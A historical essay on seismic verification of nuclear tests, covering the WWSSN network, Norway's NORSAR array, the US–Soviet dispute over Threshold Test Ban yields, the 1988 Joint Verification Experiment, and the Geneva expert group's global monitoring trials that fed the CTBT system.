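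Longshot, an American nuclear test in the Aleutian Islands, shows the difference. Its surface-wave magnitude (Ms) was only 3.9, while an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude (mb) would have had an Ms of about 6.1. That gap of 2.2 units means the explosion's surface waves were about 160 times weaker (10^2.2). Longshot was unusually easy to distinguish from an earthquake. In Nevada, the average gap between explosions and earthquakes was 0.8 units, or about sixfold. Even there, the two could be distinguished down to below mb 4, according to results that researchers obtained in 1971 but did not release for several years.

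A WWSSN station recorded both waves, one on each set of instruments. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* (2019) describes how the designers shaped the instruments' response to catch surface waves from very small events, so test monitoring influenced the equipment that earthquake scientists received. With these records, seismologists could apply the comparison routinely around the world down to mb 4.5. By the later formulas, an unmuffled explosion of that magnitude would be about 5 kilotons in Nevada but only a little over 1 kiloton at the main Soviet test site.

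This is good evidence that a network in daily scientific use can produce methods, data and trained people for verification. It is weaker evidence for building a civilian system first and finding the treaty use later, because this network was built mainly to meet the Pentagon's need to identify nuclear tests, and earthquake science benefited as a result. Some earlier civilian work did contribute. Columbia University's Lamont observatory had installed slow-wave seismographs in several countries in 1956 and 1957 for an international year of geophysical research, and the National Research Council says the WWSSN's builders later drew on that experience. But these were only a handful of stations, and the world's other observatories had not standardised their instruments in sixty years of purely scientific work.

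### What the hosts knew, and who stayed out

The US government presented the network to participating nations as an advance in basic seismology and did not tell them its full surveillance purpose, according to Lund Jacobsen's *Seismograph diplomacy* (2020). This was easy because foreign scientists dealt with the Coast and Geodetic Survey, not the Pentagon. The Geological Survey's 1971 summary still mentions only earthquakes and calls the network "truly international".

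The military connection was not secret, however. ARPA's *Project Vela Proceedings of Symposium, October 1960* covered the layout of the worldwide network alongside a series of test explosions. A journal paper from the same period, *VELA UNIFORM, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, gave the purpose in its title. A host who followed American seismology could have found out who was paying and why. The scientific benefits were real, and hosts could use the records for whatever they liked. But the hosts apparently did not get a plain statement that their station would help the United States watch other countries' nuclear tests, which a government might have wanted to consider before agreeing.

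The United States invited institutions in the Eastern Bloc, but none joined. China, France and the French-speaking African countries also stayed out. France was testing nuclear weapons underground in Algeria, and several of the new stations recorded its explosion of May 1962, which may help explain why it stayed out. Every issue of a newsletter promoting the network worldwide carried a map of the stations, and the empty space over the Soviet Union suggested to readers that the Soviet government had chosen not to help advance seismology.

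The Soviet Union had its own network of matching instruments, which differed from the American ones. International scientific bodies had set up World Data Centers in both countries in the 1950s, and from 1973 these centers exchanged copies of records from important earthquakes. The two networks were still separate, and neither government had to rely on the exchange for its security.

The WWSSN is therefore weak evidence on whether joint work makes rivals trust each other. The United States designed it, supplied the instruments and ran the data centre, and the Soviet Union declined to take part. The seismologists who later praised it were judging a research tool, and their governments had mostly been friendly to Washington from the start. The network may even have confirmed Khrushchev's suspicion that Western interest in monitoring was a cover for spying, since a rival invited into a "civilian"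 project will look at who pays for it.

### An array in Norway

ARPA's researchers concluded that even good single stations could not detect and identify enough small explosions. They turned to arrays, groups of seismometers whose signals a computer combines. A wave from a distant explosion reaches each seismometer at a slightly different time. The computer shifts the recordings so the wave lines up, then adds them, which strengthens the signal while random background noise partly cancels. Trying different shifts also reveals the direction the wave came from. Ideally, combining N seismometers improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √N.

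The Pentagon first built arrays in the United States, including one in Montana with 525 sensors spread across 200 km. In May 1967 it asked Norway for a site, because the geology there was well suited to recording events in the Soviet Union. Foreign minister John Lyng told a parliamentary committee this in June, a day after the newspaper *Aftenposten* had published the details of the proposal. The Norwegian parliament approved the agreement unanimously and without debate. Even the Socialist People's Party, which was usually wary of cooperation with the United States, supported it. The two governments signed it on 15 June 1968.

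The agreement stated its purpose more openly than the presentation of the WWSSN had. The array was to collect data on earthquakes and nuclear explosions to develop ways of verifying a future comprehensive test ban. The data could be shared openly, and either government could end the agreement with a year's notice from mid-1971. ARPA paid to build and operate the array. Norway's defence research establishment built it, and in 1970 a civilian research council took over and founded an institution called NORSAR to run it.

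The finished NORSAR array was 110 km across and had 22 clusters, each with six seismometers for fast vibrations and one station for slow ones. Combining the 132 fast-vibration seismometers could in theory improve the signal by a factor of about 11, enough to lower the detection threshold by one unit of magnitude. The real gain was smaller because a wave changes shape as it crosses 110 km of varied rock. NORSAR also became the first site outside the United States on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

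Ringdal and colleagues all worked at NORSAR, and Ringdal directed it for twenty years, so they naturally see its founding as a turning point. But the documents they cite show that a host state can accept an openly declared monitoring purpose. However, Norway was a NATO ally of the United States and had suffered fallout from Soviet tests in the Arctic. A state that expected the instruments to be used to monitor its own activities would have faced a very different decision. NORSAR's scientists later became important in the multilateral trials that preceded the comprehensive test ban.

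### After the Pentagon stopped paying

The WWSSN cost less than $1 million a year to run. In 1967, with the network essentially complete, Vela Uniform began to withdraw its funding, and the civilian agency in charge did not get enough money to replace it. The National Science Foundation then provided $283,500 a year, about $184,000 of it for the foreign stations and the rest for the data centre, and some American institutions took over their own stations. By the mid-1970s technicians had not visited three-quarters of the stations for five years, and the quality of the records was starting to fall.

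The Geological Survey, which had taken over the network's maintenance, asked for direct funding for 1976, but its parent department removed the request. The Survey asked again for 1977, and the White House budget office removed that request too. The council's panel estimated that the network needed at least $860,000 a year.

Advocates of early joint monitoring hope that everyday users will help pay for a system until a treaty needs it. The WWSSN's scientific value was not enough to secure its funding. It had enthusiastic users around the world and had helped transform a science, yet it nearly collapsed for lack of a sum that was tiny by military standards. Its users were researchers who depended on public money themselves, and no civilian agency had ever planned to pay for it. A system with paying commercial customers might do better.

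ARPA's wider spending on seismic research and arrays also fell, from $31 million in 1970 to $9 million in 1975. Universities kept receiving about $6 million a year, so the cuts must have fallen mainly on large equipment and other work outside the universities. On 1 April 1976, when the NORSAR array had been in full operation for about five years, ARPA told the Norwegian research council that it would pay for only a smaller version of the array. ARPA now preferred to fund a worldwide network of improved single stations.

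## 1974 to 1990: American and Soviet scientists measure each other's explosions

In April 1976, as the Pentagon cut back its support for the array in Norway, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit on underground tests took effect. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from exploding anything larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Stations all over the world could detect and identify an explosion of that size, but seismologists also had to measure its yield to check the limit. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. These accusations depended heavily on a correction for the rock under the Soviet test site. In 1988, the two governments let each other's scientists measure an explosion at close range.

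Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. Monitoring had little to do with their choice of limit. As van der Vink and Paine recount, the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. Stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits. The limit did not take effect until 1976, which gave both countries time to test bigger warheads first, and the United States tested some with yields two to seven times the limit.

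Van der Vink and Paine were both involved in the dispute they describe. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study of it for Congress, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group that put seismometers in Kazakhstan in 1986.

To improve measurements, the treaty required each country, once both had ratified it, to give the other the yields of two past explosions for every geologically distinct part of its test sites. But President Carter wanted a complete ban on testing, and he withdrew the treaty from the Senate because opponents might have attached conditions that blocked such a ban. The Senate later failed twice to complete ratification, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions well enough. Their doubts helped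 delay the data exchange, which would have improved the measurements, until June 1988. However, many experts doubted that the exchange would help much, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other declared.

### The rock under the test site

Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion with the formula

mb = a + b log₁₀(Y)

where mb is the body-wave magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant b is the amount by which the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and it depends on the rock at and below the test site.

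*The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) also cites the formulas already used for the early tests, in which magnitude = a + b log₁₀(Y) and Y is the yield in kilotons. At the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk, a is 4.45 and b is 0.75. In Nevada, a is 3.92 and b is 0.81. A magnitude of 6.1 therefore indicates a yield of about 158 kilotons at Semipalatinsk, where log₁₀(Y) is (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.2, but about 490 kilotons in Nevada, where log₁₀(Y) is (6.1 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 2.69. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test near the limit would conclude that its yield was more than three times the limit.

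The difference comes mainly from the Earth's upper mantle, the layer beneath the crust. Under Nevada it is unusually hot, possibly partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of P-waves passing through it. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old and cold and transmits them well. American analysts had derived their formula from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where the mantle is also hot, so they had to subtract a correction from the magnitude of a Soviet test before applying the formula.

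American seismologists had known this since the 1960s. Longshot, the 1965 test in the Aleutian Islands, had a yield of 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300. They could also estimate the correction for Kazakhstan without going there. Surface waves mostly bypass the hot mantle, and so do Lg waves, which travel through the crust. Researchers compared Nevada and Soviet explosions that produced equally strong surface or Lg waves and found that the Soviet ones had P-wave magnitudes 0.3 to 0.4 higher.

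In 1976 the US Air Force, which ran the official monitoring network, nevertheless began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel unanimously accepted that its yield estimates needed correcting. But it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be sure not to underestimate a Soviet test.

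By the formulas above, a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 6.08 at Semipalatinsk and 5.68 in Nevada, so the full correction is 0.4. An analyst who subtracts only half of that, 0.2, and then uses the Nevada formula gets about 265 kilotons. The constants that the US government used were secret, so this example only illustrates the size of the error. Halving the correction as a precaution against missing violations could therefore make a lawful test look like a serious violation. The government increased the correction several times in later years, as more evidence came in.

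### Reading the errors

Even with the right correction, individual estimates vary by chance. Officials usually described American measurements as accurate to "a factor of two", meaning that if the Soviet Union repeatedly exploded exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really have been 300. They did not mention that a 300-kiloton explosion had only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less. It was just as likely to be measured at 600 or more, and a government planning to cheat could not know in advance which way the error would go.

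A smaller violation was easier to hide. Assuming the same spread of errors, a single 200-kiloton test would have had about a one-in-five chance of being estimated at 150 kilotons or less. A series of such tests would have been harder to hide, because random errors tend to cancel. Over ten tests, the error in the average shrinks from a factor of 2 to about 1.25, so tests at 200 kilotons would probably stand out from tests at 150. Averaging would not remove the error from a wrong site correction, which shifts every estimate in the same direction.

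Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about ten had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the same method gave estimates above the limit for about as many American tests. One would expect this if both countries were testing up to the limit. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University concluded that the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, people who believed the Soviet Union was cheating put the yields at 260 to 800 kilotons.

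The accusers had one piece of evidence that did not depend on the site correction. The largest explosions at Semipalatinsk became much larger about two years after the limit took effect. If the Soviet Union had been testing up to the limit at first, it must have exceeded it afterwards. But Soviet testers may have stayed well below the limit at first, or moved their larger tests to Semipalatinsk from the Arctic. The yields there had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. Statistical studies at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designed American warheads and had no obvious reason to favour the Soviet case, also found that the Soviet Union appeared to be observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

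### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985 and suspended Soviet nuclear tests that August. The Reagan administration declined to join the moratorium. In October Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that foreigners could set up seismometers around the Semipalatinsk test site. Thomas Cochran, an NRDC physicist who was already promoting stations at both countries' test sites, and his co-authors later called this an astonishing reversal of Soviet secrecy.

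The Soviet Union had agreed once before to admit an American seismic station, but inviting Americans to the edge of a nuclear test site was a much bigger concession. In 1979 the United States proposed a station at Obninsk, south-west of Moscow, and the Soviet government accepted a few months later. By then the US government had decided it could not supply the equipment, because of export controls it had imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

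In May 1986, the NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement that let American seismologists set up three stations within 125 miles (200 km) of the Soviet test site, and let Soviet seismologists do the same around the American site in Nevada. In the Los Angeles Times article *UC San Diego Seismologists*, one of the Americans spoke of "a strong suspicion" that Soviet motives were not just scientific, but still expected to do valuable experiments.

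The first station began work on 9 July. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) reports that it met the specifications for a new worldwide earthquake network that American universities were planning, so the equipment suited ordinary earthquake research. But the project's purpose was arms control from the start. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) described it as a demonstration of how seismic stations inside a country could verify a test ban.

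The project was private only on the American side. The Soviet leadership approved the agreement, put Velikhov in charge and instructed the foreign ministry to tell Washington that the government supported it. Velikhov said in July that the project was non-governmental because Washington had not proposed joint work. According to the Los Angeles Times, US officials refused in October to let Soviet scientists visit the station sites in Nevada, on the grounds that the scientists did not represent their government.

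For the first seven months the stations had no nuclear explosions to record. They gathered data on background noise and on how well seismic waves travelled through the region. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the tests, so the stations closest to the test site could not measure the explosions that the two governments were arguing about.

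In September 1987 a joint team set off three chemical explosions in Kazakhstan to measure them. Two shots of about 9 tons produced magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, according to Khalturin and colleagues. A third, of 20 tons, blew out of the ground, so less of its energy went into the rock and its magnitude was only 2.7. One station 255 km away clearly recorded a shot of about 10 tons even while waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving.

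These results were useful for a ban on very small tests, where seismologists disagreed about how much high-frequency recordings from inside the country would help. The results could not settle the argument over the 150-kiloton limit, because a test at the limit is 15,000 times larger than a 10-ton explosion and nobody could assume that the same formula would hold over such a range.

In April 1988, Soviet scientists in turn brought their own instruments to Nevada to measure a series of ten-ton chemical explosions. Cochran concluded that the Soviet Union would find it harder to monitor a complete test ban than the United States would, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*. American tests were harder to detect because of the same hot rock that made them look small.

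The project did little to change the Reagan administration's position. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, which seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the idea, although a Pentagon official had complained to Congress that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet explosions. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that stations on Soviet soil would have no practical use in checking its preferred method. It also complained that too little data supported the seismologists' claims of accuracy.

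### A cable beside the bomb

The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. Before a test, engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, short-circuiting it at the point the wave has reached. Instruments on the surface track how fast the undamaged part shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so analysts can work out the yield if they know the properties of the rock.

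This method also infers yield from the movement of rock, although officials called it a direct measurement. For a test of about 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the position of the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Analysts also have to decide which few milliseconds of the recording to use. For an American explosion of 62 kilotons in granite, one interval gives an average estimate of 110 kilotons and a narrower one gives 60. Analysts knew which to prefer because they had measured earlier tests in similar rock.

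The administration said that CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons and wanted to use the cable on every such test. The Office of Technology Assessment put the error of the best seismic methods at a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 without calibration. It thought seismology could match CORRTEX once scientists had calibrated the Soviet site by recording a few explosions there whose yields they knew independently. It suggested using CORRTEX for those few explosions and seismology from then on. Administration witnesses called the Office's study flawed but gave Congress no technical evidence against it, even when the committee asked.

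The choice also mattered for a complete test ban, because a cable cannot detect a secret test. It works only if the tester announces the explosion and lets foreigners drill beside it. Frank Gaffney, who had been responsible for nuclear policy at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this limitation as an advantage, because the more time negotiators spent on methods that were useless for a complete ban, the easier it would be to resist one. Gaffney opposed a ban himself, so he had no reason to invent a motive that would embarrass its opponents.

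### The Joint Verification Experiment

In December 1987 the two foreign ministers agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country would let the other measure an explosion at its test site. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with several dozen Soviet scientists as guests. American scientists used CORRTEX to measure the second on 14 September at Semipalatinsk, which had been closed to foreigners for most of its history. Some AI researchers now cite the experiment as a model.

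The Nevada result embarrassed the method's supporters. According to the *Washington Post*, CORRTEX measured the explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the yield the Americans had planned. Its headline was "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". The State Department said the explosion was within the limit.

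The cable very likely performed as its supporters had promised, since an error of a factor of 1.3 would allow readings from about 108 to 182 kilotons if the true yield was 140. One explosion cannot show that seismology is more accurate, and the figure of 140 came from a government with an interest in the comparison. But the State Department had treated a reading above 150 kilotons as compatible with a lawful test. Two months earlier, the head of the US arms control agency had told Congress that Soviet violations were likely because the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

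In Kazakhstan, seismologists finally recorded a nuclear explosion from nearby. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) uses data from four stations about 160 to 740 km away. It estimates a yield of 118 kilotons from Lg waves, using a formula derived from American tests. P-waves at distant stations gave an estimate of 112 kilotons after the site correction. The close agreement is good evidence for the correction, because hot rock in the mantle barely affects Lg waves.

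Outsiders could not compare these estimates with the official yield. The Soviet Union had given the United States figures for this explosion and five earlier ones, but the US government refused to release them. Cochran testified that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had told him his government did not object to publication. The NRDC and a lawyers' group sued under the Freedom of Information Act, but a court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved. US officials could use the data to calibrate their own formula, but independent seismologists could not check the result.

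Soviet scientists partly filled the gap in 1989 by publishing details of 96 earlier tests at Semipalatinsk. For four of the more recent explosions, seismologists had both a published yield and a measurement of Lg waves from the array in Norway. The readings matched the yields to within a factor of 1.3, the accuracy that the administration claimed for CORRTEX. Four explosions are a small sample, and the Soviet Union had reported the yields itself. But *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (Howe, Ekström and Richards, 2020) also found a remarkably good fit between re-measured magnitudes and the yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s.

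### From the experiment to ratification

In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol to the treaty. For tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons, each side could use the cable method at the other's test site and take readings from three seismic stations on the other's territory. It drew directly on the experiment, in which both sides had worked out how foreign teams could drill, install cables and record data beside a nuclear weapon without learning how the weapon worked. The US Senate unanimously approved ratification on 25 September.

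The American accusations had already softened in February 1990, when the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and reported instead that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. This is some support for the trust claim, because the change came after the two sides had exchanged yields and measured each other's explosions. But the president had also changed, and relations had improved on almost every other subject. The earlier private project is a cleaner test, and it had no such effect. The American seismologists had been working in Kazakhstan for nearly two years when the Reagan administration repeated the charge in June 1988.

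Joint measurement gave scientists known yields for explosions at Semipalatinsk, which reduced the error in the site correction. Most seismologists had already reached roughly the right answer from distant recordings. In May 1988, three months before the experiment, the Office of Technology Assessment published its finding that Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. The new measurements therefore mattered mainly because they gave governments a result that they had helped to produce and could defend to the Senate.

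Gorbachev's rise made the measurements possible. Velikhov was one of his advisers, although the American scientists who knew Velikhov in 1983 and 1984 had been unaware of this (von Hippel 2013). The project needed the approval of the Soviet leadership, so Amramina and Pilipenko go too far when they conclude, in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet–American Project"), that private organisations can achieve what politicians cannot. *The paradox of state strength*, a study of Soviet and Russian security policy, offers a better explanation. In a highly centralised state, a few scientists who could persuade the leader could change policy quickly. Disarmament advocates from several countries had considerable influence on Soviet testing policy in the 1980s, but they became less effective after 1989, even though the political system was more open.

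The private project did show that the Soviet Union would accept foreign seismic stations. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities agreed with the Academy to install more of them for earthquake research, and planned about 20 across the country. Hansen (1989) found in early results that these stations could measure Lg waves from Semipalatinsk up to 1.5 magnitude units smaller than the array in Norway could, or about 30 times weaker. A project designed to verify a ban had opened the way for a civilian network, whereas advocates of shared monitoring usually propose starting with the civilian network.

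It is less clear that the private project led to the Joint Verification Experiment. The administration had been promoting its cable method for years, and the experiment was mainly a trial of that method. Some US officials did find unofficial research useful, and in 1989 Physics Today described them as treating independent scientists like scouts who explored technical questions that government experts could later take up. The private project's scientists had already dealt with visas, equipment and access to a closed region, but nobody has shown that the official teams needed their help.

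In February 1989 two underground Soviet tests leaked radioactive gas, and a mass movement in Kazakhstan demanded the closure of the test site. The Soviet Union set off its last explosion there that October and its last anywhere, in the Arctic, on 24 October 1990. It stopped testing for reasons that had little to do with the accuracy of yield estimates. The treaty entered into force that December, so American scientists never used the new protocol to measure a Soviet explosion.

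## 1976 to 1996: rehearsing a seismic monitoring system before negotiations

While the United States and the Soviet Union argued over the size of each other's explosions, seismologists from both countries met regularly in Geneva to plan a monitoring network for a complete test ban. They worked for twenty years and ran three worldwide trials of the system, whereas the experts of 1958 had designed their network in seven weeks, with good records of only one underground explosion. The third trial was still running when governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in September 1996, and many of its stations and most of its software became part of the treaty's International Monitoring System (IMS).

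### The Group of Scientific Experts

The idea of a standing group of experts came from Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment. According to Console, a meeting of experts in July 1973 convinced them that occasional meetings would not produce results and that a standing group needed a clear mandate from governments. Sweden formally proposed such a group to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976), the Geneva forum where Eastern, Western and non-aligned states negotiated arms control. The conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

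The group had to specify a worldwide network of existing and planned stations, a way to send their data, and centres to process it. Its members included the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, most of the Soviet Union's allies, India and Japan. By 1984, experts from 30 states had taken part, with China as an observer. Governments appointed the experts, who adopted their reports by consensus.

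Peter Basham, one of the Canadian members, reported to his government in confidence, so his accounts are franker than the members' later recollections. Basham (1977) notes in *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* that the group never formally discussed how states would use the data to judge compliance, because this was outside its terms of reference.

The restriction made consensus easier, but the members also avoided some technical questions because they were politically awkward. From the first meeting, the United States objected to any discussion of how to estimate the yield of an explosion, so the group moved the subject to an appendix. In 1977 the Swedish drafter cut all the appendix's figures and tables, along with a section on the differences between the American and Soviet test sites. The Swedes had decided not to press anything controversial while the United States, the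 Soviet Union and Britain were negotiating a complete test ban. In the 1980s, the differences between the sites made lawful Soviet tests look like violations. An explanation signed by both governments' seismologists might have made the accusations harder to sustain.

### A design for governments that did not trust each other

Under the plan the group published in March 1978, more than 50 stations would provide two kinds of data. Level I data were measurements read from a seismogram, such as a wave's arrival time, strength and main frequency. Level II data were the recorded waveforms, which a centre would request only for events of special interest because a telex line carried about 80 bits a second. In the second test, in 1991, traffic reached 3.1 megabytes a day. A telex line would have needed three and a half days to send one day's traffic.

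The Soviet Union took part but revealed little. Basham's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (1977) records that by February 1977 it had still not said which stations it would offer. The American delegate, hoping to obtain some Soviet seismograms, half-seriously suggested that every country send samples to Canada for a standard measurement of background noise. The Soviet delegate replied that this would be too much work for the Canadians.

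That summer the Soviet delegates objected to the phrase "national centres" but accepted a description of centres "under the complete control of the State within which they are located". They also insisted on more than one international centre, including one in the Soviet Union, although several delegates said that a single centre was technically enough. The group conceded and justified the extra centres on grounds of reliability. Norway wanted a trial of the whole system with results by the end of 1978. The Soviet Union proposed to hold one only after a treaty had entered into force, which would have been too late for the results to inform the negotiations.

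The members also had to settle who would decide whether an event was an explosion. The American, British and Soviet governments all wanted to decide for themselves. Basham reports that Swedish delegates accepted this in private but pressed in formal meetings for the centres to collect as much identification data as possible. Finland and Norway seemed to want a powerful centre that would do the verification itself. The group agreed on centres that would locate events and pass on the data. Its third report to the Conference on Disarmament (1984), as the Geneva forum was by then called, describes the purpose as helping states with "their national verification". Under this design, a government had to trust the recordings but could draw its own conclusion instead of relying on an international official's.

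### Three worldwide tests

By 1984 the Soviet Union no longer insisted that a treaty come first. The World Meteorological Organization had agreed that, from December 1983, the network countries use to exchange weather reports would also carry regular seismic data, so the first test could run on an existing civilian system. The figures below come from Ringdal and colleagues.

| Test | Participation | Data exchanged | Data centres |
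|---|---|---|---|
| First, October–December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Measurements only | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) |
| Second, April–June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Measurements and sections of waveform | The same three and Canberra |
| Third, from January 1995 to early 2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations, 60 countries (by 2000) | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, sections on request from auxiliary ones | Arlington |

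In the first test, the data centres had to work out which measurements from different stations belonged to the same event. A station typically reports ten or more signals a day, so 75 stations would send at least 750. There are about 13 billion ways to pick four signals out of 750. The traditional method was to guess a location, look for signals that had arrived at the right times, and adjust the guess.

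Although American–Soviet relations were very poor at the time of the test, Moscow ran one of the three centres, which is good evidence that joint technical work can continue when political relations are bad. The results were modest, and the test showed that the stations needed better equipment and more standardisation. The group had already warned in its report that spring that reading so many measurements put a heavy load on staff, and that the southern hemisphere had too few good stations.

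The second test added waveforms, which let analysts at a centre check doubtful measurements. A Soviet explosion in 1979 shows why this matters. Engineers set off a third of a kiloton in a Ukrainian coal mine to clear it of methane. The large array in Norway detected the explosion automatically from 2,200 km away but placed it almost 500 km from the true site, and an analyst left it out of the published bulletin because the signal was poor. When a Russian newspaper revealed the explosion in 1992, the Norwegians found it in their automatic lists but could not reanalyse it, because they had kept the waveforms for only a year. A review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, says of the American and Soviet tests that the array's records "had them all", but the record of a small explosion could be just an entry in a list that nobody had followed up.

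In the second test, the participants recorded about 3,000 events in 42 days. The four centres analysed the data separately and took turns merging their results into one list. The experience convinced the group that a treaty needed only one centre, as several delegates had said in 1977. The test also showed that the signal-matching software could not handle a larger network.

### Small arrays and a search by location

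In 1979, scientists at NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that ran the large array, began experimenting with six seismometers spread over only two kilometres. Like the large array, the small one could measure the direction a wave came from. The delay between the P-wave and the slower Lg wave gave the distance. If the P-wave travels at 8 km a second and the Lg wave at 3.5, each extra second of delay adds about 6 km. A single site could therefore locate an event that would normally need several stations around it. In the first trials, its locations differed from those of the whole Nordic network by a median of 30 km, and the network's own locations were uncertain by 10 to 30 km.

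The finished array, NORESS, opened in 1985 with 25 seismometers, and other countries copied it. In December 1988 the Soviet Union set off a test explosion of only 0.2 kilotons in Kazakhstan. Ringdal and colleagues know of only two stations outside the Soviet Union that reported it automatically, NORESS and the older Norwegian array.

The second advance came in 1989, when two NORSAR scientists developed a way to match signals by starting from possible locations instead of from the signals. The global version covers the Earth with 2,562 points, roughly one for every 200,000 square kilometres. For each point and possible starting time, the computer calculates when waves would reach every station and counts the stations that reported a signal at the right time. If enough did, it declares an event and searches the area on a finer grid. Analysts then check the result. The third test adopted this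 method for the whole world.

### What the treaty inherited

The group planned the third test as a trial of the complete system. Primary stations sent data continuously to a centre in Arlington, which used it to detect events. Auxiliary stations sent data only when the centre requested it to improve a location. The treaty kept the two kinds of station and the single centre, which it placed in Vienna. It also kept the principle that governments judge events for themselves and that the centre gives them the raw data and its own analysis.

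Console counts 99,212 events in the bulletins that the Arlington centre issued between January 1995 and February 2000, more than 50 a day. Nearly all these events are harmless, so the staff got constant practice even though no treaty was in force. The American and international earthquake agencies also used the bulletins to improve their own.

The United States paid for most of this. The centre had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year, and the United States also paid for many of the links to stations abroad. Other countries funded their own contributions. In November 1993, with treaty talks about to start, Congress decided that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, should move away from seismic arrays because the technology was mature. NORSAR had to look for Norwegian money to keep its small arrays running, and got some from a government programme on nuclear safety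 in the far north. The worldwide network of the 1960s had also lost military funding partly because it had succeeded as a research project.

### IRIS and open stations

The Group of Scientific Experts was preparing for a treaty from the start, so its record is better evidence for starting early than for starting with a civilian purpose. The closest civilian counterpart was the network of the Incorporated Research Institutions for Seismology (IRIS), which American universities founded in 1984. IRIS installed modern digital stations for earthquake research and made the recordings available to anyone. These stations were bound to be useful for arms control as well, since Basham (1976), in *Canada's Role in International Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Test Ban*, had already told his government that a network for locating explosions is essentially the same as one for monitoring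 the world's earthquakes.

In 1988 the IRIS consortium agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put stations across the Soviet Union. In the early 1990s it helped set up further networks in Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan. The Kyrgyz stations are roughly 1,000 km from both the former Soviet test site and the Chinese one, close enough to record small events that distant arrays would miss.

The stations also gave analysts a record of ordinary earthquakes to compare a suspicious event with. Earthquakes in different regions produce different signals, so an analyst has to know what is normal for the area. Swedish experts told Basham in 1977 that they measured every event they could, partly to build up this knowledge. Research stations add to it by recording earthquakes all year. Their data are open, so a university seismologist can check a government's claim about an explosion, whereas the treaty's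 centre supplies its data to member states. IRIS also distributes the data from the group's second test.

Open exchange still depended on the host state. In 1992 NORSAR and a Russian institute on the Kola Peninsula built a small seismic array together and linked it to Norway by satellite. The two institutes exchanged data for 28 years, mostly on earthquakes and mine blasts in the Arctic. In 2020 new Russian rules banned sending waveforms to foreign organisations, and the exchange ended that September.

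### Trust among the experts

Ringdal and colleagues write that a "high degree of trust" developed within the group over the years, and that by the third test its members settled most questions easily. Console recalls that Donald Springer, an American member, invited all the experts to a reception at his hotel once every session. These accounts come from former members looking back on a success, but there is no reason to doubt that the members got on well.

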